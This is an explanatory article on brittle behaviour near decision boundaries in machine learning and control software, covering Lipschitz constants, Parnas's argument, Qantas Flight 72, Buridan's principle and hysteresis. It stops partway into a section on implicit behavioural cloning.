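# Abrupt failure at the edges: decision boundaries in machine learning and discontinuous behaviour in control software

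## Decision boundaries, training data and control loops

Software that drives machines, sorts images or recommends treatments can work well on thousands of cases and then fail badly on one more. Sometimes the failing case looks almost identical to one the software handled correctly, and sometimes it is unlike anything the builders prepared for. Engineers and AI researchers call the software "brittle" in both situations, although the causes and remedies differ. Such failures matter most in safety-critical systems, which the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes as systems whose failure can injure people or damage the environment. Its examples include aircraft flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and collision avoidance in cars.

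A car with an automatic emergency brake illustrates nearly all the concepts. A camera films the road, and a program turns each image into a score between 0 and 1 for "obstacle ahead". If the score is above 0.5, the braking controller brakes hard. Otherwise, it does not apply the brakes.

There are two mathematical functions here, meaning rules that give exactly one output for each input. The first maps an image to a score, and the second maps a score to a braking command from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking). A controller is a function of the second kind, from measurements to actions, whether a programmer wrote it or a computer learned it from data. Machine learning researchers usually call a controller a policy.

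Suppose a van is parked at the roadside with one corner slightly over the lane marking. One camera frame gets a score of 0.49. A cloud passes, the shadow under the van darkens a little, and the next frame gets 0.51. A passenger would see no difference between the two frames, but the car continues at full speed after the first and brakes as hard as it can after the second.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the chosen answer changes from one option to another. For the braking controller, it is a single point, the score 0.5. For the car as a whole, it is the set of all images that score exactly 0.5, which form a surface in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The margin of an input is its distance from the nearest decision boundary, so a score of 0.49 has a margin of 0.01 and a score of 0.95 has a margin of 0.45. An image with a large margin in its score may still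 be close to the boundary in the space of images, because how much it has to change before its score drops from 0.95 to 0.5 depends on how steeply the score varies from one image to the next.

### Jumps and steep regions

A function is continuous if you can keep the change in its output as small as you like by making the change in its input small enough. The threshold controller is continuous everywhere except at a score of 0.5. Near 0.8, the score can move by 0.2 in either direction without affecting the brakes. At 0.5 there is no braking, but any increase, even to 0.5000001, causes full braking. This jump is a discontinuity. Ordinary programming does not prevent such jumps, which is the core of the software engineer David Parnas's argument about why software is hard to trust.

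Continuity is a yes-or-no property, but engineers usually find it more useful to have a number for how sharply a function can change. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For a braking command b, this means |b(s) − b(t)| ≤ L·|s − t| for every pair of scores s and t. The threshold controller has no Lipschitz constant. Between scores of 0.49 and 0.51, the command changes by 1 while the score changes by 0.02, so L must be at least 50. Scores of 0.4999 and 0.5001 require an L of at least 5,000, and the required value grows without limit as the scores on either side of the threshold get closer together.

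An obvious repair is to replace the threshold with an S-shaped curve, known as the logistic function:

b(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(s − 0.5)))

The number k sets how sharply the curve rises. The curve's slope at any point is k·b·(1 − b), which reaches its maximum of k/4 at the score 0.5, where b is one half. For a smooth function of one variable, the greatest slope is also the Lipschitz constant, so the constant is 1 when k = 4 and 100 when k = 400. The braking commands, as percentages of full braking, are as follows.

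| Score | Threshold | Curve with k = 400 | Curve with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 2 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.51 | 100 | 98 | 51 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 88 |

Both curves are continuous and smooth in the strict mathematical sense, but only the one with k = 4 is gentle. With k = 400, the two frames of the van still produce nearly opposite actions, and the passenger would not notice that the discontinuity was gone. This part of the curve is a steep region, where the function is continuous but a small change in input produces a large change in output. Unlike a jump, a steep region becomes harmless if the input is steady enough. To keep the braking command within one percentage point, the score must stay within 0.0001 on the steep curve, but only within 0.01 on the gentle one. If flicker in the camera image moves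 the score by 0.02 from frame to frame, the continuity of the steep curve has no practical use.

The table also shows that the gentle curve, with k = 4, applies 12 percent braking on an empty road and never more than 88 percent, even for a certain obstacle. A straight line from 0 to 1 would avoid this defect with the same Lipschitz constant of 1, which is the lowest possible for any function that goes from no braking to full braking over the same range of scores. But the straight line still applies half braking whenever a shadow scores 0.5, which may be too weak to stop the car and strong enough to surprise the driver behind.

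A car can brake abruptly after a small change in the image even if its controller responds gradually to the model's score. If a change of one unit in the image can move the score by at most L₁, and a change of one unit in the score can move the brakes by at most L₂, then a change of one unit in the image can move the brakes by at most L₁ × L₂. A small L₂ is therefore little help when L₁ is large. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change a model's answer, exploit a large L₁.

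### Where the score comes from

In a modern car, the program that produces the score is normally a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable numerical parameters. Developers train the network instead of writing its rules by hand. In supervised learning, the most common method, they collect images, label each with the right answer ("obstacle" or "clear road"), and run an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to reduce a measure of the network's errors on those images. The National Academies point out that the errors rarely reach zero, and that even a network with no errors on its training images is not guaranteed to classify the next image correctly after deployment.

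The training distribution is the range of situations the examples came from and how often each occurred. Suppose the braking network's examples come from one year of driving in a flat, dry city, mostly by day. They include thousands of parked vans, perhaps two horses and no snow. Frequency matters as well as range, because the two examples with horses contribute very little to the total error that training reduces.

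An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those that the training distribution produces, such as a white lorry lying on its side across a snowy mountain road. The National Academies say that a learned model "cannot be trusted" on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. This warning is hard to act on, they explain, because a camera image has so many pixel values that every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel, so distance does not separate familiar scenes from strange ones. Many projects also train on data gathered for another purpose, with no plan for what it should cover. A person can easily recognise the lorry in the snow as unusual, but no general method defines the boundary of coverage for all images, and existing techniques have difficulty telling whether a new input lies inside it.

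### The car changes what the camera films

So far we have considered each image separately. In a moving car, however, braking slows the car and tips its nose down, and both change the next image. Engineers call this a closed loop, meaning that the controller's actions change the measurements it receives next.

In a closed loop, the threshold controller can repeatedly apply and release the brakes even when nothing on the road changes. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary van and a score of 0.51 triggers the brakes. The nose dips, more bare asphalt fills the camera frame, and the score falls to 0.49. The brakes release, the nose rises, and the score returns to 0.51, so the car jerks as the cycle repeats. A program that sorts photographs does not have this problem, because a wrong label on one photograph does not affect the next photograph. A closed loop can also lead the car into situations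 missing from its training data. If it brakes a little late, it gets closer to the van than the careful drivers in the training data ever did, and its camera records kinds of images that the data lack.

### Three failures under one word

The braking example can fail in three ways that people describe as brittle. We can tell them apart by imagining a very slight change to the input on which the car did the wrong thing and asking whether and how the braking command would change.

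Where the command jumps at the boundary, any alteration that moves the input across it switches the command between no braking and full braking, however small the alteration is. In a steep region, a small alteration can also change the command a lot, but the change shrinks once the alteration is small enough. Both problems occur only close to a particular score, and an input with a large margin in the image itself is safe from them.

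A confident error on an out-of-distribution input, by contrast, may persist when the image changes slightly. If the lorry in the snow gets a score of 0.02, brightening the image a little or shifting it by a pixel might only change the score to 0.03. The error is "confident" only in the sense that its score is almost as far from the decision boundary as possible. The network has no separate measure of how well its training prepared it for the scene, so a score of 0.02 for the lorry can't be distinguished from a score of 0.02 for an empty city street.

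The smoother controller does not help here either. With k = 4, it commands 13 percent braking at a score of 0.02, compared with 12 percent at a score of zero. A low Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's answers change with its input, but has no bearing on whether they are right. A network that gave every image a score of 0.02 would have a Lipschitz constant of zero, the lowest possible value, and the car would never stop for anything.

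These mechanisms are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In 2018 an autonomous Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the car's perception system switched back and forth between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Such switching is expected near decision boundaries. But a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road may also be an unusual sight in training data, and an unusual input can land near a boundary. The labels alone are not enough to determine which mechanism was at work, and quite possibly both were.

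### "Brittleness" in the 1980s

The word "brittle" is older than the systems it now mostly describes. In the 1980s the leading commercial form of AI was the expert system, a program that held a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, called these programs brittle because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers originally had in mind, and because they "usually don't recognize their own limitations". Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness in the face of unforeseen problems as one of the two main obstacles to building large software, alongside the labour involved. They proposed an enormous store of everyday knowledge that a program could fall back on when its specialist rules failed.

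The lasting image of this kind of failure is a cliff. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) described expert systems as operating on a high plateau of competence and falling steeply when they reach the edge of what they know. They added that people fall too, but from a broader plateau and more gracefully, because they can draw on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar broken circuit can still try switching it off and on again. A program for skin diseases has no such general knowledge, and Lenat and Feigenbaum joked that it might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body.

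The plateau and cliff show how well a program performs across different kinds of problem, not what it outputs. A program can drop from excellent to useless while its output stays the same. The cliff is easy to misread, partly because of the vocabulary. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a retrospective on the expert systems boom, still defines brittleness as unreliable results "at the boundary or outside the scope of their knowledge". That boundary is the limit of a program's knowledge, which is not necessarily connected to a decision boundary such as the score 0.5.

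McCarthy's own example is the same kind of failure as the lorry in the snow. MYCIN was an expert system that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis, and it performed about as well as specialists in that field. Its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but included no concept of illness or death. If a user reported cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. McCarthy remarked that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then, and that a competent physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. The case was not close to any threshold. When a user entered bacteria missing from MYCIN's lists, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it replied "unrecognized response", so the physician at least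 knew to look elsewhere. Cholera was on the lists, so MYCIN gave its advice in the same form as any other.

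## Why small input changes can produce large changes in ordinary software

MYCIN gave bad advice about cholera because its rules lacked a piece of knowledge. Software can also fail on inputs that its programmers understood well, because a program can treat two nearly equal inputs in completely different ways. The best-known account of why this makes software hard to trust is Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). David Parnas had spent more than eight years working on software for military aircraft, and he sat on a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned defence against nuclear missiles. He resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. The first explains why software in general is unreliable.

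### Parnas's argument

Parnas divides engineered products into analog, discrete-state and hybrid systems. The components of an analog system have infinitely many stable states, and continuous functions describe the system's behaviour. In a discrete-state system, such as a circuit of relays, each component has a finite number of stable states. A hybrid system mixes the two. Parnas's example is an electrical circuit containing diodes, which have a few operating states and behave continuously within each.

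Before digital computers, engineers could rely on continuity to rule out surprises. Parnas writes that an analog system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in its outputs. If a beam sags 10 millimetres under one tonne and 20 under two, engineers don't need to test it separately at 1.5 tonnes. They still have to design the system so that every component stays within its normal operating range, and test that it does.

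Engineers could not apply continuous mathematics to discrete-state systems, but these systems were small enough to test completely. A traffic signal with ten relays has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, and a technician can test them all. For a hybrid system, engineers could list the few discrete states and apply continuous mathematics within each.

Computers were the first discrete-state systems with enormous numbers of states. Parnas argues that their hardware has remained manageable because manufacturers build it from many copies of very small circuits. They can test one circuit exhaustively and rely on its copies to behave the same way. Design errors in hardware are rare and usually occur in the parts that do not repeat.

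Software lacks the repeated structure of digital hardware, since there is seldom a good reason to write the same code many times. It also has far more states. A program that stores ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ possible states, about 10⁹⁶, so exhaustive testing is impossible. The mathematics of analog engineering does not help, because the functions that describe the program are not continuous. Parnas calls this a fundamental difference that better technology will not remove. He says that dividing a program into small modules helps, but that interactions between modules still cause surprises because nobody can keep them all in mind.

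The word "correspondingly" is a weak point in the argument, because a continuous function can be as steep as the braking curve with k = 400. An analog system is free of surprises only if its components also respond at a moderate rate, meaning that their Lipschitz constants are not too large. Parnas's requirement that components stay within their normal range presumably goes a long way towards ensuring this, though he doesn't say so.

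### A smooth function for every program

In *Defining software by continuous, smooth functions*, Demillo and Lipton (1991) challenged the claim that continuous mathematics does not apply to software. They treated software as a rule that takes a machine from one discrete state to the next. They proved that for every such rule there is a smooth function on the real numbers that gives the same result on all legal states and has exactly the same complexity. They suggested that nothing in principle prevents software engineers from using classical analysis.

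A smooth function can match a program on every legal state because those states are isolated points, and the function can take any values between them. It can also do this without being more complex than the program. For example, computers work with bits, which are 0 or 1, and with logical operations on them. We can replace "not x" with 1 − x, and "x and y" with x multiplied by y. Both formulas agree with the logic whenever x and y are 0 or 1, both are smooth everywhere in between, and each replaces one logical operation with one arithmetic operation.

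If the braking computer stores scores to two decimal places, the command is 0 at a score of 0.50 and 1 at the next possible score, 0.51. By the theorem, a smooth function passes through both points, but it has to rise by 1 over a distance of 0.01, so its slope must reach at least 100 somewhere between them. The car still brakes exactly as abruptly as before. Smoothness alone therefore guarantees very little about behaviour, and any protection has to come from a bound on how steep the function can be.

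A referee had raised a different objection to the theorem, arguing that software is discontinuous in the sense that small changes to the code result in large changes in behaviour. Demillo and Lipton answered that this notion of discontinuity was vague. In *Comments on "Defining software by continuous smooth functions"*, Foo (1993) accepted their theorem but thought that a more natural measure than discontinuity could capture the referee's intuition without the vagueness.

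The referee was talking about a different kind of input change, an edit to the program itself. If a programmer replaces "above 0.5" with "below 0.5" in the braking controller, the car brakes on empty roads and drives into obstacles. No bound on how the original program responds to its data limits the effect of that edit.

### Proving that a program is continuous

Some programs should not be continuous. A login system, for example, should reject a password even if only one character is wrong. In 2002, the software-testing researcher Dick Hamlet asked which software ought to be continuous. He favoured continuity where it makes sense, but concluded that mechanical tests for it were impractical in programs with loops, which are instructions the computer repeats until some condition holds.

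A decade later, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012), in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, answered both Parnas and Hamlet with a largely automatic method of proof. They agree that the main source of jumps is the "if" statement, which makes the computer run one branch of the code or another. But a branch causes a jump only if the two sides give different results at the point where the program switches between them. One of their example programs replaces a number x with x/2 if x is above 2, and with −5x + 11 otherwise. At x = 2 both formulas give 1, so the program is continuous. If the 11 were a 12, the second formula would give 2 at that point, and the output would jump.

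One method finds the inputs at which a condition can flip and uses an automatic theorem prover to check that both branches give the same result there. Sorting passes this check even though the classic sorting algorithms contain many branches. Bubble sort, for example, swaps two neighbouring numbers if the left one is larger. The decision can flip only when the two numbers are equal, and then swapping them makes no difference.

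For a loop, the method proves that one pass is continuous and then extends the result to any number of passes. It also has to show that an extra pass near the stopping point would change nothing. In some algorithms, a single pass is not continuous. Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, for example, can process tied locations in a different order after a tiny change in the data. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore treat all the passes in a tie as one step.

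They have to prove continuity first, because a program can have small slopes on both sides of a jump. They then find a Lipschitz constant by bounding the slope along each path through the code, multiplying the bounds of successive steps, and taking the largest result. For the program with x/2 and −5x + 11, the slopes have sizes 1/2 and 5, so the constant is 5.

The researchers tried the method on 13 continuous algorithms. It verified 11 of them but failed on two, including quicksort. It found the best possible Lipschitz constant for nine of the 11. For the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm it gave N² instead of N, where N is the number of links in the network, so the bound was 100 times too high for a network of 100 links. For the Floyd–Warshall algorithm the bound was exponential in N³, too large to be useful. The proofs also assume unlimited numerical precision, which real computers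 lack, and people sometimes have to supply hints about loops.

These results weaken Parnas's claim that continuous mathematics cannot help with software, but the examples are small textbook algorithms. Chaudhuri and colleagues say that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and they propose the method for identifying the parts that are. A single algorithm can also be continuous in one output and discontinuous in another. Suppose a navigation program finds two routes that both take 30 minutes. A ten-second delay on one route changes the reported travel time by at most ten seconds, but it can switch the recommended route to the other side of the city.

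They also warn in their paper against relying on continuity alone. A program that computes eˣ is continuous, but at x = 20, an input error of 0.001 changes the output by about 485,000.

### How steepness multiplies the tests

*Technical Perspective*, a short commentary published with the paper, connects continuity to everyday testing. If a program computes the right square root for 10, 100 and 1,000, we expect it to work for the numbers in between as well. This doesn't follow logically, because the program could do something entirely different at 101. The commentary argues that testing works in practice because programmers "naturally strive toward continuity". That opinion is plausible but not backed by measurements. However, a known Lipschitz constant can turn the expectation about untested inputs into a guarantee.

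Suppose a program has n inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output changes by at most L times the largest change in any one input. To find the output everywhere to within a tolerance e, we can divide each input's range into equal intervals of width h and run one test at the centre of every cell in the resulting grid. Each input is then within h/2 of its value in the nearest test, so the output differs from the tested one by at most L·h/2. To keep this difference within e, we need h to be at most 2e/L, which means at least L/(2e) intervals per input and (L/(2e))ⁿ tests in total.

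| Lipschitz constant L | Tests for 1 input | Tests for 3 inputs | Tests for 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 100 | 1 million | 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |

The table uses e = 0.05. With three inputs and one test per second, the gentle program with L = 1 takes about 17 minutes to test, and the steep one with L = 100 takes almost 32 years. A program with a jump has no valid L, and any grid, however fine, may miss what happens between two of its points.

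The guarantee also requires knowing L. Tests give only a lower bound on it, because the program's output may change more sharply between test points than any test has shown. Even when L is known, the tests only fix the output to within e. Whether that output is correct also depends on how quickly the right answer changes between test points. If the right answer changes as steeply as the program's output, the error between test points can reach 2e even when the output was exactly right at every test point.

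For many programs, n is also larger than it looks. The braking controller responds to one score at a time, but other controllers remember earlier measurements, and each remembered value that can affect the output counts as another input. A fault can then depend on the timing of the measurements as well as their size.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a conventional program of this kind made an airliner pitch down suddenly in flight. Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false values to the aircraft's other systems. Two minutes later, the flight control computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, throwing almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.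 A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the events in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

The false values that mattered were readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls, so the computers automatically lower the nose when the angle passes a limit. Each of the three air data units supplied its own reading, and the computers checked all three 25 times a second.

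For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three values, which a single faulty unit cannot distort much. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong too. The computers therefore averaged the readings from sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast the result could change.

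The computers used two timers to handle suspicious readings. If any reading differed from the median by more than a set threshold for longer than one second, the computers ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. As soon as reading 1 or 2 crossed the threshold, the computers also stopped using current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. When the hold ended, they took one fresh average of readings 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or applying the usual limit on its rate of change.

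A single short spike passed harmlessly during the hold, but two spikes with the wrong spacing could cause a pitch-down, as Airbus's simulation of the first one shows.

| Time from first spike | Reading 1 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3°, correct | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | First spike begins | 2.3°, held |
| Before 1 second | First spike ends, too soon for the computers to reject the unit | 2.3°, held |
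| 1.2 seconds | Second spike present, 50.6° | 26°, the unchecked average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Second spike ends | Falls gradually from 26° |

At 26°, two automatic protections were active at once. One moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose) by 4° and the other by 6°. The limit on the rate of change, which normally softened the effect of bad readings, now delayed the return to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch.

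A small shift in timing would have prevented this. If the second spike had ended a tenth of a second before the hold expired, the computers would never have used it. A longer fault would also have been safer, because if the first spike had lasted more than a second, the computers would have rejected the unit and averaged the two good readings.

The backup computers did not help much, because they followed the same rule. Each computer had two channels that checked each other's calculations, and different teams had written the channels' software to the same specification. The channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, and during the first pitch-down this produced a mismatch large enough for the main computer to lose control of the elevators. Another computer took over and commanded the second pitch-down when a more complicated series of spikes arrived.

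The A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, originally had the same filter as the older A320, which had no 1.2-second hold. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct sensor 1. Airbus redesigned the filter and added the hold. Its engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest that the aircraft could safely rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so they required a fresh reading at the end. The change solved the problem from the test flight but created a new one.

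Airbus assessed how the new filter would respond to runaway readings and spikes from a single unit, and concluded that it could handle any failure of one unit. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience there were very few on any one flight. The unit supplier's failure analysis did not include repeated, undetected spikes. Airbus also told the investigators that it was not practical to test every combination of inputs to such a complex system. A 1.2-second hold covers 30 readings from each of three units, or 90 inputs, so even with L = 1 and e = 0.05 a grid would need 10⁹⁰ tests.

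In over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, this was the only known case in which the flaw changed an aircraft's flight path. According to the ATSB, that rate was within the certification limit for failures of this severity. The computers also behaved as specified, so a perfect check of the code against the specification would have found nothing wrong.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with a unit that produced such spikes. It then redesigned the angle-of-attack filter so that repeated spikes from one unit could no longer cause the same accident. The false values probably arose when a unit's processor attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, but the investigators never found the trigger. The supplier therefore improved the unit's self-test so that it was more likely to detect the fault if it recurred. Airbus also reviewed how the flight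 control computers processed other air data and found further weaknesses with repeated spikes. None was significant, and all required one of the three units to be out of action already.

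## Choosing one action from a continuous measurement

Airbus could remove the flaw behind Flight 72 by redesigning a filter, but no redesign can remove every abrupt change, because many machines have to pick one of a few actions from a measurement that varies continuously. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that such a machine cannot both behave continuously and always decide on time. He knew the problem from the design of computer circuits, but his proof applies equally to drivers, robots and animals.

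### The donkey, the train and the tree

The name comes from a puzzle, usually credited to the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, about a donkey that stands exactly halfway between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either.

Lamport put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1, with the donkey starting at some position x between them. Let A(t, x) be the donkey's position after t seconds. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A(t, 0) = 0 and A(t, 1) = 1 for all t. Lamport assumed that the donkey is a physical mechanism, so its later position is a continuous function of its starting position. A continuous function that equals 0 at one end and 1 at the other takes every value in between. For any time t, some starting positions therefore leave the donkey still between the bales, and by continuity these positions include a whole interval. If t is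 longer than a donkey can live without food, a donkey that starts at any of these positions starves.

Buridan's principle generalizes this result. A continuous mechanism that must make a discrete choice from a continuous input may take arbitrarily long to decide. It can keep to a deadline only if outcomes between the options are allowed.

The proof assumes nothing about how the donkey decides, so a better decision rule does not help. Lamport's example is a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and then either crosses ahead of the train or waits for it. The driver crosses after arriving long before the train, but has to wait if the train gets there first. By continuity, some arrival time in between puts the car on the track just as the train reaches the crossing.

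Lamport argues that the common suggestion that the driver wait when undecided does not solve the problem, because the driver must then decide whether he is undecided. The new rule replaces the boundary between "go" and "wait" with one between "clearly safe" and "too close to call", and an arrival time can fall on that boundary just as easily. In his notes on the history of *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport mentions a 2008 newspaper proposal to settle very close elections by tossing a coin. Votes are whole numbers, so the principle does not strictly apply, but the proposal has a similar flaw, because the losing side could still go to court over whether the result was close enough for a coin toss.

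Random disturbances do not help either. A vibration can knock a ball off a knife edge, but it is just as likely to keep a ball balanced that would otherwise have fallen. Noise therefore prevents anyone from starving the donkey deliberately, but the donkey can still starve by accident.

A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road will hit it from some starting positions if he keeps his speed. He can avoid this by slowing down gradually, by an amount that depends continuously on how close his path comes to the trunk, and stopping before he reaches it. This adds no new yes-or-no decision. It works because the car can move in two dimensions, so its possible positions at any moment can form an unbroken curve that passes in front of the tree. The driver at the crossing can't do the same, because his car moves only forwards or backwards, and any unbroken range of positions from one side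 to the other includes the track. However, the driver at the tree may sit in front of it for a long time before choosing a side.

### How computers decide on time

A computer seems to violate the principle whenever it compares a score with 0.5 and gets an answer within a fixed time. This is possible because the score is already a stored number. Each stored bit is a voltage in one of two separate ranges, and the computer doesn't read the bit while it is changing. The possible inputs are therefore isolated points, and the output can jump from one to the next. Clocked software decides on time, but it gives opposite answers to nearly equal scores on either side of 0.5.

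The continuous decision still happens, but earlier, when circuits turn the light on the camera sensor into digits. It also happens whenever a computer has to react to a device that does not share its clock. Suppose a device raises a flag by changing a voltage from 0 to 5, and the computer reads the flag halfway through the change. The computer may then pass on 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as a 0 and others as a 1, with unpredictable results. Lamport says engineers overlooked this for years because they did not believe binary circuits could produce values between 0 and 1.

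Their solution was to allow more time. A ball near the top of a ridge shows why this works so well. Suppose the ball rolls away at a speed proportional to its distance from the crest, so that d(t) = d₀·exp(t/τ), where d₀ is the starting distance and τ is a constant of the circuit. The decision is made when the ball reaches some distance D. It is still unmade at time t only if the ball started within D·exp(−t/τ) of the crest, a range that shrinks exponentially. If τ is one nanosecond, about one starting point in 22,000 leaves the decision unmade after 10 nanoseconds, and about one in ten trillion does after 30.

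A computer can therefore wait a few instructions before responding to the flag, which makes indecision much less likely than other kinds of failure. It could also wait as long as necessary, but most computers run on a fixed clock.

A car allows less time for a decision, because at 30 metres per second it travels three metres in a tenth of a second. A safety monitor that must decide whether to override the main controller has the same deadline. Lamport suspects that human indecision causes some accidents, but he calls this an open question because investigators are unlikely to look for a cause they have never considered.

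### Steering around an obstacle

A related result in control engineering applies to robots that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. If a feedback rule sets the robot's velocity as a continuous function of its position, and the rule does not change over time, it cannot bring the robot to the goal from every starting point.

To see why, imagine robots starting at every point of a ring around the obstacle, like an elastic band around a post. Under a continuous rule, robots that start close together can't suddenly separate, so the band can stretch and bend but not break. If every robot avoided the obstacle and reached the goal, the whole band would end up bunched on one side of the post, which is impossible without cutting the band or lifting it over the top.

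Some robots must therefore get stuck. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) reports at least one unwanted rest point per obstacle. It typically lies behind the obstacle, where the pull towards the goal and the push away from the obstacle cancel out. At best, a continuous rule can succeed from almost every starting point.

A guarantee for almost every starting position may not be enough, even though a robot is unlikely to start at exactly the wrong place. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021) point out in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* that arbitrarily small worst-case disturbances can make a robot settle away from the goal. Their controller stores which of three modes it is in. In one mode the robot heads straight for the goal, and in the other two it slides around the obstacle towards one of two auxiliary points. They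 prove that a point-sized robot avoids the obstacles and reaches the goal from every permitted starting position, provided that the obstacles are non-overlapping ellipsoids. The controller achieves this by switching abruptly between modes, and its action depends on the stored mode as well as the robot's position.

### Chattering, hysteresis and blending

A controller that switches between actions without remembering its previous choice can be just as dangerous as one that follows a continuous rule. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022) describes a simulated vehicle that had learned to steer around an obstacle by choosing the action with the highest predicted reward. It passed safely when it started slightly to one side of the midline, but drove into the obstacle when it started on the midline with small errors in its position measurements. The errors probably kept changing which side of the midline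 the vehicle appeared to be on, so its left and right commands cancelled out.

Engineers call this rapid switching "chattering". The usual remedy is hysteresis, or using different thresholds for switching on and off. The table compares two braking controllers on the same ten camera frames. One brakes whenever the score is above 0.50. The other starts braking above 0.55 and stops only below 0.45.

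| Frame | Score | Single threshold | With hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | Off | Off |
| 2 | 0.51 | On | Off |
| 3 | 0.49 | Off | Off |
| 4 | 0.53 | On | Off |
| 5 | 0.56 | On | On |
| 6 | 0.52 | On | On |
| 7 | 0.48 | Off | On |
| 8 | 0.51 | On | On |
| 9 | 0.46 | Off | On |
| 10 | 0.44 | Off | Off |

The command changes six times with the single threshold and twice with hysteresis. Hysteresis also stops the cycle in which braking dips the car's nose and lowers the score by 0.02, because the brakes release only if the score falls by more than 0.10.

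The disadvantage is that the brakes come on later, in frame 5 instead of frame 2. At 25 frames per second, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers another 3.6 metres in those three frames. A wider gap between the thresholds tolerates more flicker but adds more delay. Hysteresis prevents repeated switching, but the jumps remain, since a score of 0.5499 leaves the brakes off and 0.5501 applies them fully.

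*Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) tested hysteresis by keeping one trained policy for a wheeled robot and changing only the logic that carried out the policy's choices. Without hysteresis, the robot reversed its heading more often.

Blending avoids the jump by mixing the commands of two modes, as the gentle braking curve did with no braking and full braking. Lamport's example is ordering half chocolate and half vanilla when you can't choose between them. This works only if the mixture is acceptable. Half braking may be tolerable, but blending 10 degrees left with 10 degrees right steers the car straight into the tree.

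### How a network learns to aim at the tree

A neural network can learn this bad blend even if no driver in its training data drove straight ahead. In imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, developers train a network to reproduce the actions of human demonstrators, often by minimising the average squared difference between its actions and theirs.

Suppose that half the drivers approaching a certain tree steer 10 degrees left and half steer 10 degrees right. If we count left as negative and the network steers by a degrees, its average squared error is

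½(a + 10)² + ½(a − 10)² = a² + 100

The error is lowest at a = 0, where it equals 100, compared with 200 for either safe action. By this measure, driving into the tree is the best action, so more data and better optimisation only bring the network closer to it. If 70 percent of the drivers pass on the right, the error is lowest at the average, 4 degrees right, which may still hit the trunk. *RoCUS* (2020), a paper on understanding robot controllers, gives this as the reason not to train a navigation network on squared error. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a simulated agent between opposite goals hardly moved when its policy could represent only a single bell curve of actions, because the goals averaged out.

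Part of the problem remains even if every driver passes on the side with more room. The data then contain no contradictions, but the correct action still jumps from left to right as the tree's position changes. A continuous network has to pass through every steering angle in between, including straight at the tree. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that some tasks have no safe continuous policy, and in its vehicle experiments a continuous policy inevitably violated the safety constraints. A low Lipschitz constant was desirable for the braking controller, even if it could not make the score correct, but in this steering task it makes the car crash.

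### Policies that can choose a side

In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) train a network that takes an observation and a possible action and returns a number called the energy. Training makes the energy low for actions like the demonstrator's and high for others. To act, the robot searches for the action with the lowest energy.

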